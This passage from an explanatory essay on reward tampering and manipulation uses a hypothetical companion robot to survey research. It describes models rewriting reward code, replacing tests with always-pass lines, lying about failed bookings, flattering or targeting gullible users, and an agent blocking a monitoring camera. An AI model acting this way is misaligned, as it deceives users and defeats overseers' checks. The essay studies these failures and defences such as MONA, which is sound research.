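Assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether the agent could take over, so only assumptions 1 to 4 matter for the tablet. Cohen has described cases in which these assumptions fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards may find the world of chess a far simpler explanation than a computer with a memory cell that stores its score, which would break assumption 3. An agent that plans only a minute ahead loses a larger share of what it cares about by spending ten seconds on a test than one that plans further ahead. An agent that has stopped learning has nothing to gain from the test.

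Anna's robot lives in a house full of screens and cameras, expects to be there for years, and is still learning, so none of these exceptions helps it much. But the argument works only if the robot also treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue. If the robot already wants Anna to be well, it learns from the test how its reward works but has no reason to change its plans. Similarly, a man who learned which brain chemical makes his sister's visits pleasant would not have to start wanting the chemical instead of the visits.

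### Wanting what came before the reward

Turner argues that training doesn't usually produce an agent that wants reward. In "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022), an essay on his website, TurnTrout, he says that reward changes the agent, but that the agent only sometimes wants it. For example, suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends and takes a bite. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If the person wasn't thinking about reward, there is no thought about reward to strengthen.

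Turner applies this to an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever the AI was computing as it picked up the rubbish. The AI later learns that the button causes these changes, and considers pressing it. Pressing it would only make the AI more likely to press it again. An AI that has come to want a tidy room has no obvious use for that and has a reason to refuse, because an AI that cared only about the button would stop tidying.

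His denial concerns reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Anna's robot would be one if it reliably chose to overwrite its reward register rather than spend an evening that does Anna good but earns no reward.

Textbooks contain proofs that certain learning methods converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner argues that these don't refute his view, because they require the agent to find out how much reward every option gives. An agent that met this condition would travel across the world to take cocaine if cocaine gave enough reward. Real agents don't try every option, and an AI that did would soon destroy itself.

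Training may select agents that get a lot of reward without selecting agents that want it, though others reason that it must do both. Turner points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly don't organise their lives around passing on as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that go to red objects.

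Cohen answered that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. Suppose an agent has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat its score as evidence about what counts as success, work out what causes the score, and do that. An agent that has learned this strategy could apply it elsewhere. He also thinks the comparison with people is misleading, because many human desires come from inborn instincts, which an agent shaped entirely by reinforcement would lack.

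Cohen's example makes it more plausible that agents that have to master new tasks quickly, which companies most want to build, would seek reward. It doesn't show that they would want the score for its own sake, since people who learn a new game chase points only until the game is over. Turner's argument about humans also has a weakness. He concedes in a note that most people, offered pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He also accepts that an agent like AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that training produces anything like AIXI.

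Even if Turner is right, Anna's robot could still prefer the tablet to her. He gives good reasons to doubt that the robot will want the 1 in its register, but no reason to think it will want Anna's enjoyment more than the smile in the camera image. Both came before every reward in its training, so his own argument about the red object implies that training selects for both equally. A robot that wanted smiling images would prefer the tablet without being a reward optimizer.

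### The video, the button and the wire

Byrnes makes a similar argument about a button. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. If the agent can see the button, Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and to seize control of the button if it can. The agent could also break open the wall and short the wire that carries the signal, but Byrnes doesn't think it would necessarily want to, even if it fully understands the wiring and keeps similar buttons for its own projects.

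In an online exchange with Byrnes, Vladimir Slepnev asked what would stop a slightly smarter agent from looking one step further along the chain. He suggested that a very dumb agent would enjoy videos of the button being pressed, because they look the same as the real thing. A smarter one would care about the actual button, and a slightly smarter one still would notice that the wire behind the button leads to the agent's own reward. A designer who wanted the agent to care about the button would have to give it exactly the right level of intelligence, and to Slepnev that seemed an awfully delicate plan.

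Byrnes answered that understanding the wire doesn't make an agent want to short it, just as understanding addictive drugs doesn't make a person want them. An agent that shorted the wire once would want to do it again, but until then it judges the plan by its old value function, which favours the button. To that agent, shorting the wire would break the best thing in the world and also brainwash it into not caring. More intelligence would not change this preference, because it doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

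Slepnev drew a different conclusion from the same example. He thought that if people refuse drugs their brains would find intensely rewarding, something other than their own learning must have attached them to reality, and he credited evolution. He suggested that designers should likewise do some of the learning outside the agent. Byrnes replied that evolution often works through reward. For example, it gave people a fear of heights, which leads them to learn many clever ways to avoid cliffs.

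Byrnes has the better argument about the step from the button to the wire, because knowing more about a cause doesn't by itself make an agent want it. But Slepnev's worry still applies if the agent ever explores the wire, or if its training has already taught it to think about reward.

The two cases differ at the step from the video to the button, which is the step that matters for Anna's robot. Byrnes explained why a learning agent would not go on watching videos of the button. The first time it watched one, it would get no reward and conclude that the video wasn't the real thing. He compared this to a jazz lover who becomes depressed, finds that her records no longer give her any pleasure, and eventually stops playing them.

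That correction depends on where the reward comes from. A video of a button doesn't press the button, so it gives no reward, but a video of a smile does set off a smile detector. When the robot first sees the recording of Anna, the register reads 1, as it would for her real smile. The process that teaches the other agent to ignore videos of buttons therefore teaches Anna's robot to like videos of Anna. Its world model may identify the video as only a recording, but the reward is evidence that recordings aren't worthless.

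### Two evenings with the tablet

A simple version of the learning rule shows how quickly this can happen. After each experience, the robot moves its value V for that activity part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose the learning rate, α (alpha), is 0.5 and the robot always chooses the activity with the higher value. Time with Anna has given an average reward of 0.6, and its value has settled there. The recording's value starts at 0 because the robot has never tried it, but it would give a reward of 1.0 every time.

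Left to itself, this robot would spend every evening with Anna. Then her nephew leaves a tablet in front of the camera, playing a video of her. The value of the recording rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is still less than 0.6, so the robot goes back to Anna. A week later he does it again, and the value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. From then on the robot prefers the recording, even though Anna is as good company as ever, and each evening it spends with the tablet strengthens the preference.

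After n exposures the value is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, so a slower learner needs more exposures. With α at 0.1, the recording overtakes Anna on the ninth exposure. Exposures can also come from the training method, since many methods make an agent occasionally try a random action to find out what reward it brings. A robot that tried the recording on one evening in a hundred would have tried it twice after about 200 evenings.

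The difference between a smile and a button shows up in the same sum. Suppose two agents each start by valuing a video at 0.6, because it looks like the real thing:

| Times watched | Video of the button (pays 0) | Video of Anna's smile (pays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

A planner that predicts reward doesn't need the nephew. If its world model includes the smile detector, it can work out that the recording will produce a reward of 1.0 and Anna 0.6, so it picks up the tablet on the first evening. This is the kind of agent Ring and Orseau had in mind and Yudkowsky feared.

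Turner and Byrnes describe a planner that judges a plan by what it has learned to want. Suppose its value function scores the recording at −0.2 because it would mean neglecting Anna. If this robot also understands how its own training works, it can predict that two evenings with the tablet would change its mind, and it might put the tablet in a drawer. But its intentions don't stop the learning rule from changing its values. If the nephew plays the recording anyway, the value goes from −0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.7, and the robot ends up preferring the tablet.

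A real value function would not keep one number per activity, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism and can't be used to predict what an actual robot would do. A richer value function might learn to enjoy the recording while still caring how Anna is. But the example does show that what a robot comes to value can depend as much on which fake it is exposed to, and when, as on how intelligent it is. If its makers turned off learning before the nephew's first visit, the recording's value would stay at 0.

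### Language models that can reach their own reward

Most of the experiments on these questions use large language models, which companies train first to predict text and then, in part, with reinforcement learning. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes a simple experiment. David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise news articles in one sentence. They rewarded the models in three ways. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but that grade didn't affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

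Africa and Ting first prove that cheating is the better choice under these conditions. If cheating always earns 1 and honest work earns at most some lower amount, cheating is better by at least the difference, however much the agent cares about the future. If Anna's company earns 0.6, the difference is 0.4.

The models behaved much as the proof suggests. On the summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the gap was overconfidence unrelated to reward. Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so an agent can perform its task well and exploit its reward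 at the same time.

This looks more like the robot with the nephew than like the planner. A model that produces grades will sometimes produce high ones, and training strengthens whatever came before the reward. The models could have learned to give themselves full marks without thinking about reward or wanting it. They were also small, and this is about the easiest way to cheat.

An earlier experiment tested whether models would take a bigger step without being trained to. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. Some models rewrote that code. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this striking but puts the rate below 1%. It adds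 that neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless removed the behaviour completely. The review considers the series of tasks artificial and says it remains uncertain whether models would do this in natural conditions.

Turner reads the same experiment as support for his view. In a later essay on TurnTrout, he gives the count as 8 in 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was obviously broken. He also separates two things that people call "reward hacking". One is specification gaming, such as when a model passes a test by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. The other is reward optimization, where a model raises the reward signal for its own sake. He argues that almost everything researchers have seen is specification gaming.

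But Turner has become less confident. He used to argue that an agent could not come to want reward early in training, because it would not yet have thoughts about reward to strengthen. He now accepts that this argument fails for language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text describes clever AIs trying to get reward, and the models might come to imitate them. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time and tampers with the signal to get it.

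Models tamper readily when they get the chance during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could edit the program checking their code learned to replace its tests with lines that print a message and always pass. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds designed to bring out known safety failures. It concludes that reward hacking follows from optimising a stand-in for the real goal with a capable model, and doesn't depend on particular training choices. Better exploration, or better ways of working out which action earned a reward, may therefore not be enough to fix it. An agent rewarded for smiles is also optimising a stand-in, so it may have the same problem.

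None of this reveals what a model wants, for the same reason that ordinary days with Anna don't reveal what her robot wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by changing what the model believes. The researchers trained models on invented documents about what the grader rewards, so that the grader appeared to want one thing and the users or developers another, and then measured whose preference the models followed.

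Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader, and more so as training went on. In a separate test, the researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards, and the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preference rose from 33% to 86%.

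This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can move a model's aims towards whatever judges it. It counts against a confident reading of Turner but doesn't refute his prediction, because following a grader's preferences is different from tampering with the signal. It also gives some support to Cohen's argument, since these models adjusted their behaviour to new information about where reward comes from. The released o3 had further training, so the results don't show how it behaves.

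All of these experiments differ from the situation in Anna's kitchen. Reward came from a grade, a test or a grader's opinion, and no model had to choose between a real person and a recording of one. Language models also start with much that Anna's robot had to learn. Before they receive any reward, they have concepts of people, happiness, fakes and reward. Training might therefore attach a model's desires early on to either the person or the reward.

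The method of changing beliefs could be adapted to find out which desire the robot has. If its makers convince it that the detector now rewards frowns, a robot that wants the reward will start upsetting Anna, while one that wants her to be happy, or just wants to see smiles, will carry on as before. If they then leave the tablet on the counter and convince the robot that recordings no longer earn a reward, a robot that wants to see smiles may still play the recording, but one that wants Anna to be happy has no reason to.

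## Changing real people so that they approve

Suppose the makers of Anna's robot solve the tablet problem by adding a sensor that distinguishes a living face from a screen, so a recording no longer earns reward. The robot now needs Anna herself, but the improved reward function doesn't require her to stay as she is. The robot can still collect more smiles by changing what she believes, what she wants or what she shows.

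### Five ways to get a smile

The robot can flatter Anna by praising soup she has burnt. AI researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they would like to hear instead of what is true or useful. The robot can also deceive her by saying it has booked her dentist's appointment when the booking failed. It can pressure her, for example by withholding her medicine. It can permanently change her preferences, for example by criticising her friends until she wants only its company. And if anyone's smile counts, it can choose whom to please and spend its evenings with a neighbour who smiles at everything.

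| Method | What changes | The smile |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Very little, at first | Sincere, though the praise was not |
| Deception | What Anna believes | Sincere, until she finds out |
| Pressure | What she shows | Insincere |
| Lasting change of preferences | What she wants | Sincere, and she would stand by it |
| Choosing whom to please | Who is in front of the camera | Sincere, but not Anna's |

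A detector that recognised only sincere smiles would rule out pressure, but not deception, flattery or a lasting change of preferences. Telling Anna the facts would undo the deception and most of the flattery. A lasting change of preferences is harder to detect because, once it has worked, Anna can know everything the robot did and still approve.

Friends often change each other's preferences, so forbidding all influence would go too far. If Anna's sister drags her to a choir she ends up loving, few people would say the sister manipulated her.

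### Which Anna should the robot please?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually describes the world with a set of states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues use the reward function to represent a person's own evaluation, and they let it change. They write θ (theta) for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter θ as well as the rest of the world. The same evening can then get different scores under different values of θ, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score to use.

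In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now rates an exposure at −100. A single exposure turns him into a believer, who rates each further one at +100. If we assume that leaving him alone scores 0, the total depends on which Bob does the rating:

| Exposures | Bob at each moment | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at the end |
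|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |

An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this when they count clicks. An AI that optimizes only for his verdict at the end will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead. They compare this second case to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people look back over finished answers and pick the better one.

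Bob's original preferences may have been bad ones, so using them is less safe than it looks. If he was already a believer when the makers recorded what he wanted, the AI will pull him back to his belief whenever he starts to have doubts. Following original preferences can also lead a person into a life he hates. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will get him to write and keep him writing, even though he can't stand the life once he is a poet.

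Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal allows only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI, which in Bob's case leaves the AI with nothing to do.

They also point out that you can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. The figures in the table would also fit a man who dreads physiotherapy but is convinced of its value after trying it once, and most people would want the AI to talk him into it. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, and the makers of Anna's robot would have to do so before they could write that judgement into a reward function.

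The robot's behavior also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it spends thirty evenings criticizing Anna's friends, which makes her glum and lowers its average reward from 0.6 to 0.3 an evening. Afterwards she depends on it, and it averages 0.9. The robot loses 30 × 0.3 = 9 in reward during the campaign and then gains 0.3 an evening, so it breaks even after another thirty evenings. If it counts later rewards in full and plans more than sixty evenings ahead, the campaign increases its total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple worlds in which a person can change only once, and permanently. If the change raises the long-run average reward, an agent that adds up ratings as they come in will bring it about, provided it plans far enough ahead.

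Planning less far ahead would stop this campaign, but it would encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets attention today but reduces trust later. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may account for the lost trust.

### Approval from someone who saw only part of it

Even if Anna's preferences stay the same, her approval could still train the robot badly, because she doesn't see everything it does. When she comes home from the shops, she sees a tidy kitchen but not how it got that way.

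Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method by which companies train chatbots on people's judgements. People compare pairs of behaviours, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and training then maximises that reward. In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever seems best given that belief. Training therefore maximises how good the behaviour looks. The gap between looks and reality has two parts, which are the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the behaviour and the average amount by which she underrates it:

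how good it looks = how good it is + overrating − underrating

If the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, it must look better than the best behaviour while being worse. By the equation, it must then involve more overrating, less underrating, or both. Lang and colleagues call more overrating *deceptive inflation* and less underrating *overjustification*. They prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training on partial views picks the wrong behaviour, as long as the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

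The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can add a command that discards error messages, so that the user sees a clean log. If she isn't suspicious enough of clean logs, training will favour hiding a failed installation over leaving the error visible. The theorem holds even if the assistant doesn't intend any of this.

Overjustification is less obvious because it gives the evaluator accurate information. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan. Anna's robot might similarly interrupt her phone calls to show her each towel it has folded.

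Designers can partly correct for this if they know what the evaluator sees and what she infers from it. Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of their software examples. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour in all four, and the corrected training produced the right behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining version, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed the errors, so no amount of feedback could show how the user would rate the difference. Outside such toy problems, designers would also need an accurate model of what each evaluator believes, and nobody has one.

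### Language models trained on a thumbs-up

Both of these papers are mainly about what training would reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated how satisfied each user would be. In every round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the best-liked with a thumbs-up and the least-liked with a thumbs-down, trained the model on those marks, and repeated the process with the new model.

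They used four kinds of conversation:

- In the therapy conversations, users described an urge such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
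- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and had a good time if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In the political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking case closely resembles Lang and colleagues' clean log. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice set-up, in which the harmful choice turns out well for the user, is unrealistic.

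It is also unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers divided the users in the therapy conversations into two groups. "Gameable" users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The others were independent and gave good ratings to sound advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their worst ideas, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the model wasn't told outright that these users were gullible.

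The group's small size offers little protection because the model can tell its members from other users. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and put off the other 98%. Once it can recognise the 2%, it can encourage drug use only with them and still please everyone else. An engineer who read a random sample of its conversations would find nearly all of them fine.

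Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. First, they mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to notice.

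Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem too. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers had the model write out its thoughts before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The same training also had harmful effects on models from Google's Gemma-2 family with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one model. But all the users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can produce flattery, deception and the targeting of susceptible people, but much weaker evidence about lasting changes to what people want. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten turns and found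 no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder version of this happened with real users. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, the company had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

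The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

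Before the release, OpenAI had a small group of users try the new model, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and it went ahead because of the users' response. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the model had become too good at getting people to like it.

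### Approval now or approval later

After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible correction for a chatbot that can't do much to change its users. Someone who enjoys being told to quit her job may feel differently six months later, and judging the system by how she feels then should make it more careful.

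In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that this would work for an AI much more capable than people. If such an AI aims for immediate approval, it will tell people what they want to hear. He thinks aiming for their eventual approval is even worse, because the surest way to get lasting approval is to take control and brainwash them. Carroll and colleagues' table shows the same thing on a small scale, since the Bob at the end is the easiest to please.

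Byrnes also considers an AI that wants to live up to an image of itself as a helpful assistant. He thinks it would still be sycophantic, since most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps insisting that they are wrong. He would prefer an AI that takes pride in finding and sharing the truth, even when this annoys people. He expects that plan to fail too, and favours it only because the alternatives look worse to him.

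The dilemma is most serious when people can't check the work. Byrnes grants, in an imaginary debate with himself, that a sycophantic AI might still be helpful with tasks that people can check. If Anna asks for a shelf, she will approve of one that holds her books, and she can see whether it does even if the AI flatters her. He replies that no such task would be enough to protect the world from other, more dangerous AIs, which is the job he has in mind. That reply matters less for a household robot, but much of what makes someone good company is hard to check, including whether their praise is honest.

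### Why people don't just admire one another

If people find it rewarding to be liked, as Byrnes believes, they seem to have the same opportunity as the robot. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked him in an online discussion what stops people from forming a group and admiring one another to get as much of this reward as possible.

Byrnes answered that people do this to some extent, since they form groups of friends and enjoy them. But he thinks admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone who feels important to us, so that dealing with them is a little nerve-racking. Suppose a man's friend Zoe will think he is wonderful whatever he does. Talking to her soon stops feeling high-stakes, so he takes her for granted and tries to impress somebody else. Byrnes added that members of such a group would still compete. If one wants to talk about trains and another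 about dinosaurs, one has to give way, and giving way is part of how people show admiration.

He warned that he doesn't understand everything about human social instincts, and some people surround themselves with flatterers for decades. But if he is broadly right, human social reward has a partial defence against manipulated companions, because a wife's smile is less rewarding when she has to smile. Anna's robot has no such defence, because its register reads 1 for the thousandth guaranteed smile just as it did for the first.

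A robot given this feature would lose interest in guaranteed approval. It would have less reason to drug Anna, but it would also have a reason to leave her for someone harder to impress as soon as she became reliably fond of it.

### Giving no credit for changing her

Some designers have tried to remove the incentive to manipulate people instead of improving the approval signal. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are hard to write a good reward for and that deliberate action could easily damage. Their main example is people's preferences. They want the agent to gain nothing by changing those preferences, and they don't try to define which preferences would be good.

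To see where the agent has something to gain, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The agent has an incentive to control Anna's preferences if a chain of arrows runs from its action to her preferences and on to its reward. Their method cuts that chain inside the calculation that scores the agent's actions:

1. The designers decide which parts of the world are delicate. Here, these are Anna's preferences.
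2. They pick a default action, such as doing nothing, and estimate how her preferences would develop if the robot took it.
3. For each action the robot might take, they work out the effects on everything else, but keep her preferences on the course from step 2.
4. They score the action by the reward in this partly imaginary world, and train the robot to choose the action with the best score.

In the real world, the campaign against Anna's friends loses 9 and then gains 0.3 an evening. In the imaginary world, her preferences never change, so the campaign loses 9 and gains nothing afterward, which means it isn't worth it however far ahead the robot plans.

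The robot may still change Anna by accident, because it also has no reason to avoid changing her. Farquhar and colleagues must therefore also assume that her preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to harm them. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens if you press in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but say that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable.

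Step 2 is also difficult in practice. Experiments can measure the quantities the method needs only for effects a single step ahead. For later effects, the designers must rely on a model of how Anna would have changed without the robot. The robot also gets no credit for good influence. If it introduced her to a choir, the score would leave out her new love of singing.

Step 1 may be the hardest part to apply to a robot companion. A joke makes Anna smile by amusing her. If her amusement counts as delicate, the method removes the reward for telling jokes along with the reward for manipulation. The makers would have to separate her mood this evening, which the robot is allowed to affect, from her lasting tastes and attachments, which are off limits. But months of small effects on her mood can change those tastes and attachments.

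### Approving each step in advance

A more recent method leaves Anna's preferences in the calculation and shortens the robot's planning instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. In MONA, training counts only the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

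reward for this step = immediate result + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the long run, which the overseer must make before seeing the results. The robot can still learn to do things that help only later, such as starting a stew at noon, because the overseer can foresee their usefulness. But it learns them from the overseer's foresight, not by discovering which actions eventually raise its reward.

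Under MONA, the robot's reward for the first evening of the campaign doesn't depend on the smiles two months later. Anna is glum that evening, so the immediate result is poor, and an overseer who hears the robot disparage her friends has no reason to approve. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward but none to control later ones.

They tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests. In the second, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then use the summaries to decide on the applications. Under ordinary training, it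 learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, but under MONA it didn't. The third was a small simulated world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, but the MONA agent did not.

The separation between approval and results was essential. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The model again learned to convey nationality, because this improved the copy's decisions. In the same way, an overseer who checked how Anna felt two months later and then rewarded the robot's earlier actions would bring back the incentive for the campaign.

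An agent trained with MONA learns only what its overseer can appreciate, so it won't discover brilliant plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at the time and later proved excellent. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer check.

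MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation that fits into a single step, and they name sycophancy as a case it can't solve, because the agent still has an incentive to make its overseer think well of the current action. Most of what Williams and colleagues' model learned took only one or two turns, so MONA would have left much of it in place. If Anna burns the soup, the robot can praise it, see her smile and collect its reward immediately, unless the overseer has tasted the soup and gives the compliment a lower score.

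## Rewards defined on the state of the world

The smile detector scores a camera image, and approval methods score what somebody thinks of the robot's behaviour. A third option is to score what the robot believes is happening to Anna. If its world model already estimates how she is, the makers could base the reward on that estimate and use the camera only to keep the estimate accurate.

### Scoring the whole history

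An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximize its reward signal. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) replaces the signal with a utility function that the agent itself applies to the futures it is considering. Dewey called this agent an observation-utility maximizer because the function scores the agent's entire history of actions and observations. To evaluate a plan, the agent multiplies the utility of each history that might follow by that history's probability, then adds up the results.

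Defining the reward on the state of the world removes the reason to overwrite the register, since no number in a register affects the score. The robot could rewrite its utility function instead, but it would evaluate that plan with its current function. The plan would score badly, because a robot with a different utility function would probably do less of what scores well under the current one.

The tablet is still a problem, because a utility function that only counts smiles among the observations will also count recorded ones. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which used the delusion box to show itself success, had a function of this kind. But a history also contains the robot's actions, so a better function could distinguish "told a joke, then saw a smile" from "held up the tablet, then saw a smile".

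Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function that resists such fakes must exist whenever some fixed way of behaving reliably gets the task done, because the function can reward exactly that behavior and nothing else. In their small grid world, where an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area, the function rewards the agent for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. As they admit, a designer who knew the right steps would find it easier to program them directly, but nobody knows the right steps for a companion robot.

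### Scoring the model

In "Model-Based Utility Functions" (2012), Hibbard described an agent that first infers a model of the world from its history, then computes utility from the state of that model. Its observations affect utility only through what they reveal about the world.

Suppose the robot's utility is 1 for an evening when Anna is well and 0 otherwise, and its world model makes these predictions:

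| Plan | Chance of a smile in the camera image | Chance that Anna is well |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Anna company | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Play the recording | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent that scores images gives finding Anna 0.6 and the tablet 1.0, so it picks up the tablet. Hibbard's agent gives them 0.8 and 0.5, so it goes to find Anna. It predicts the flawless smile on the tablet equally well, but doesn't count that prediction when it scores its options. It has no reason to choose a delusion box either, because the box would only change what the robot sees, and Anna would still spend the evening alone.

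This works because the robot scores the future using what it knows now, including that the face in front of the camera will be a recording. A robot that instead scored how confident it will be next week that Anna is well would have a reason to deceive its future self, perhaps by playing the recording and then erasing its memory of doing so.

Hibbard's agent also has a reason to keep its camera clear. Suppose Anna hasn't come down to breakfast, and the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that she is ill and a 70% chance that she is asleep. Calling the doctor is worth 1 if she is ill and 0.6 if it wakes her. Leaving her alone is worth 0 if she is ill and 1 if she is asleep.

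- Calling straight away is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.
- Leaving her alone is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.
- Looking first, then doing whichever is right, is worth 1.

Looking through the bedroom door is therefore worth 0.28, and a robot with a tablet strapped over its camera can't do it. Accurate beliefs are useful to this robot because it needs them to help Anna.

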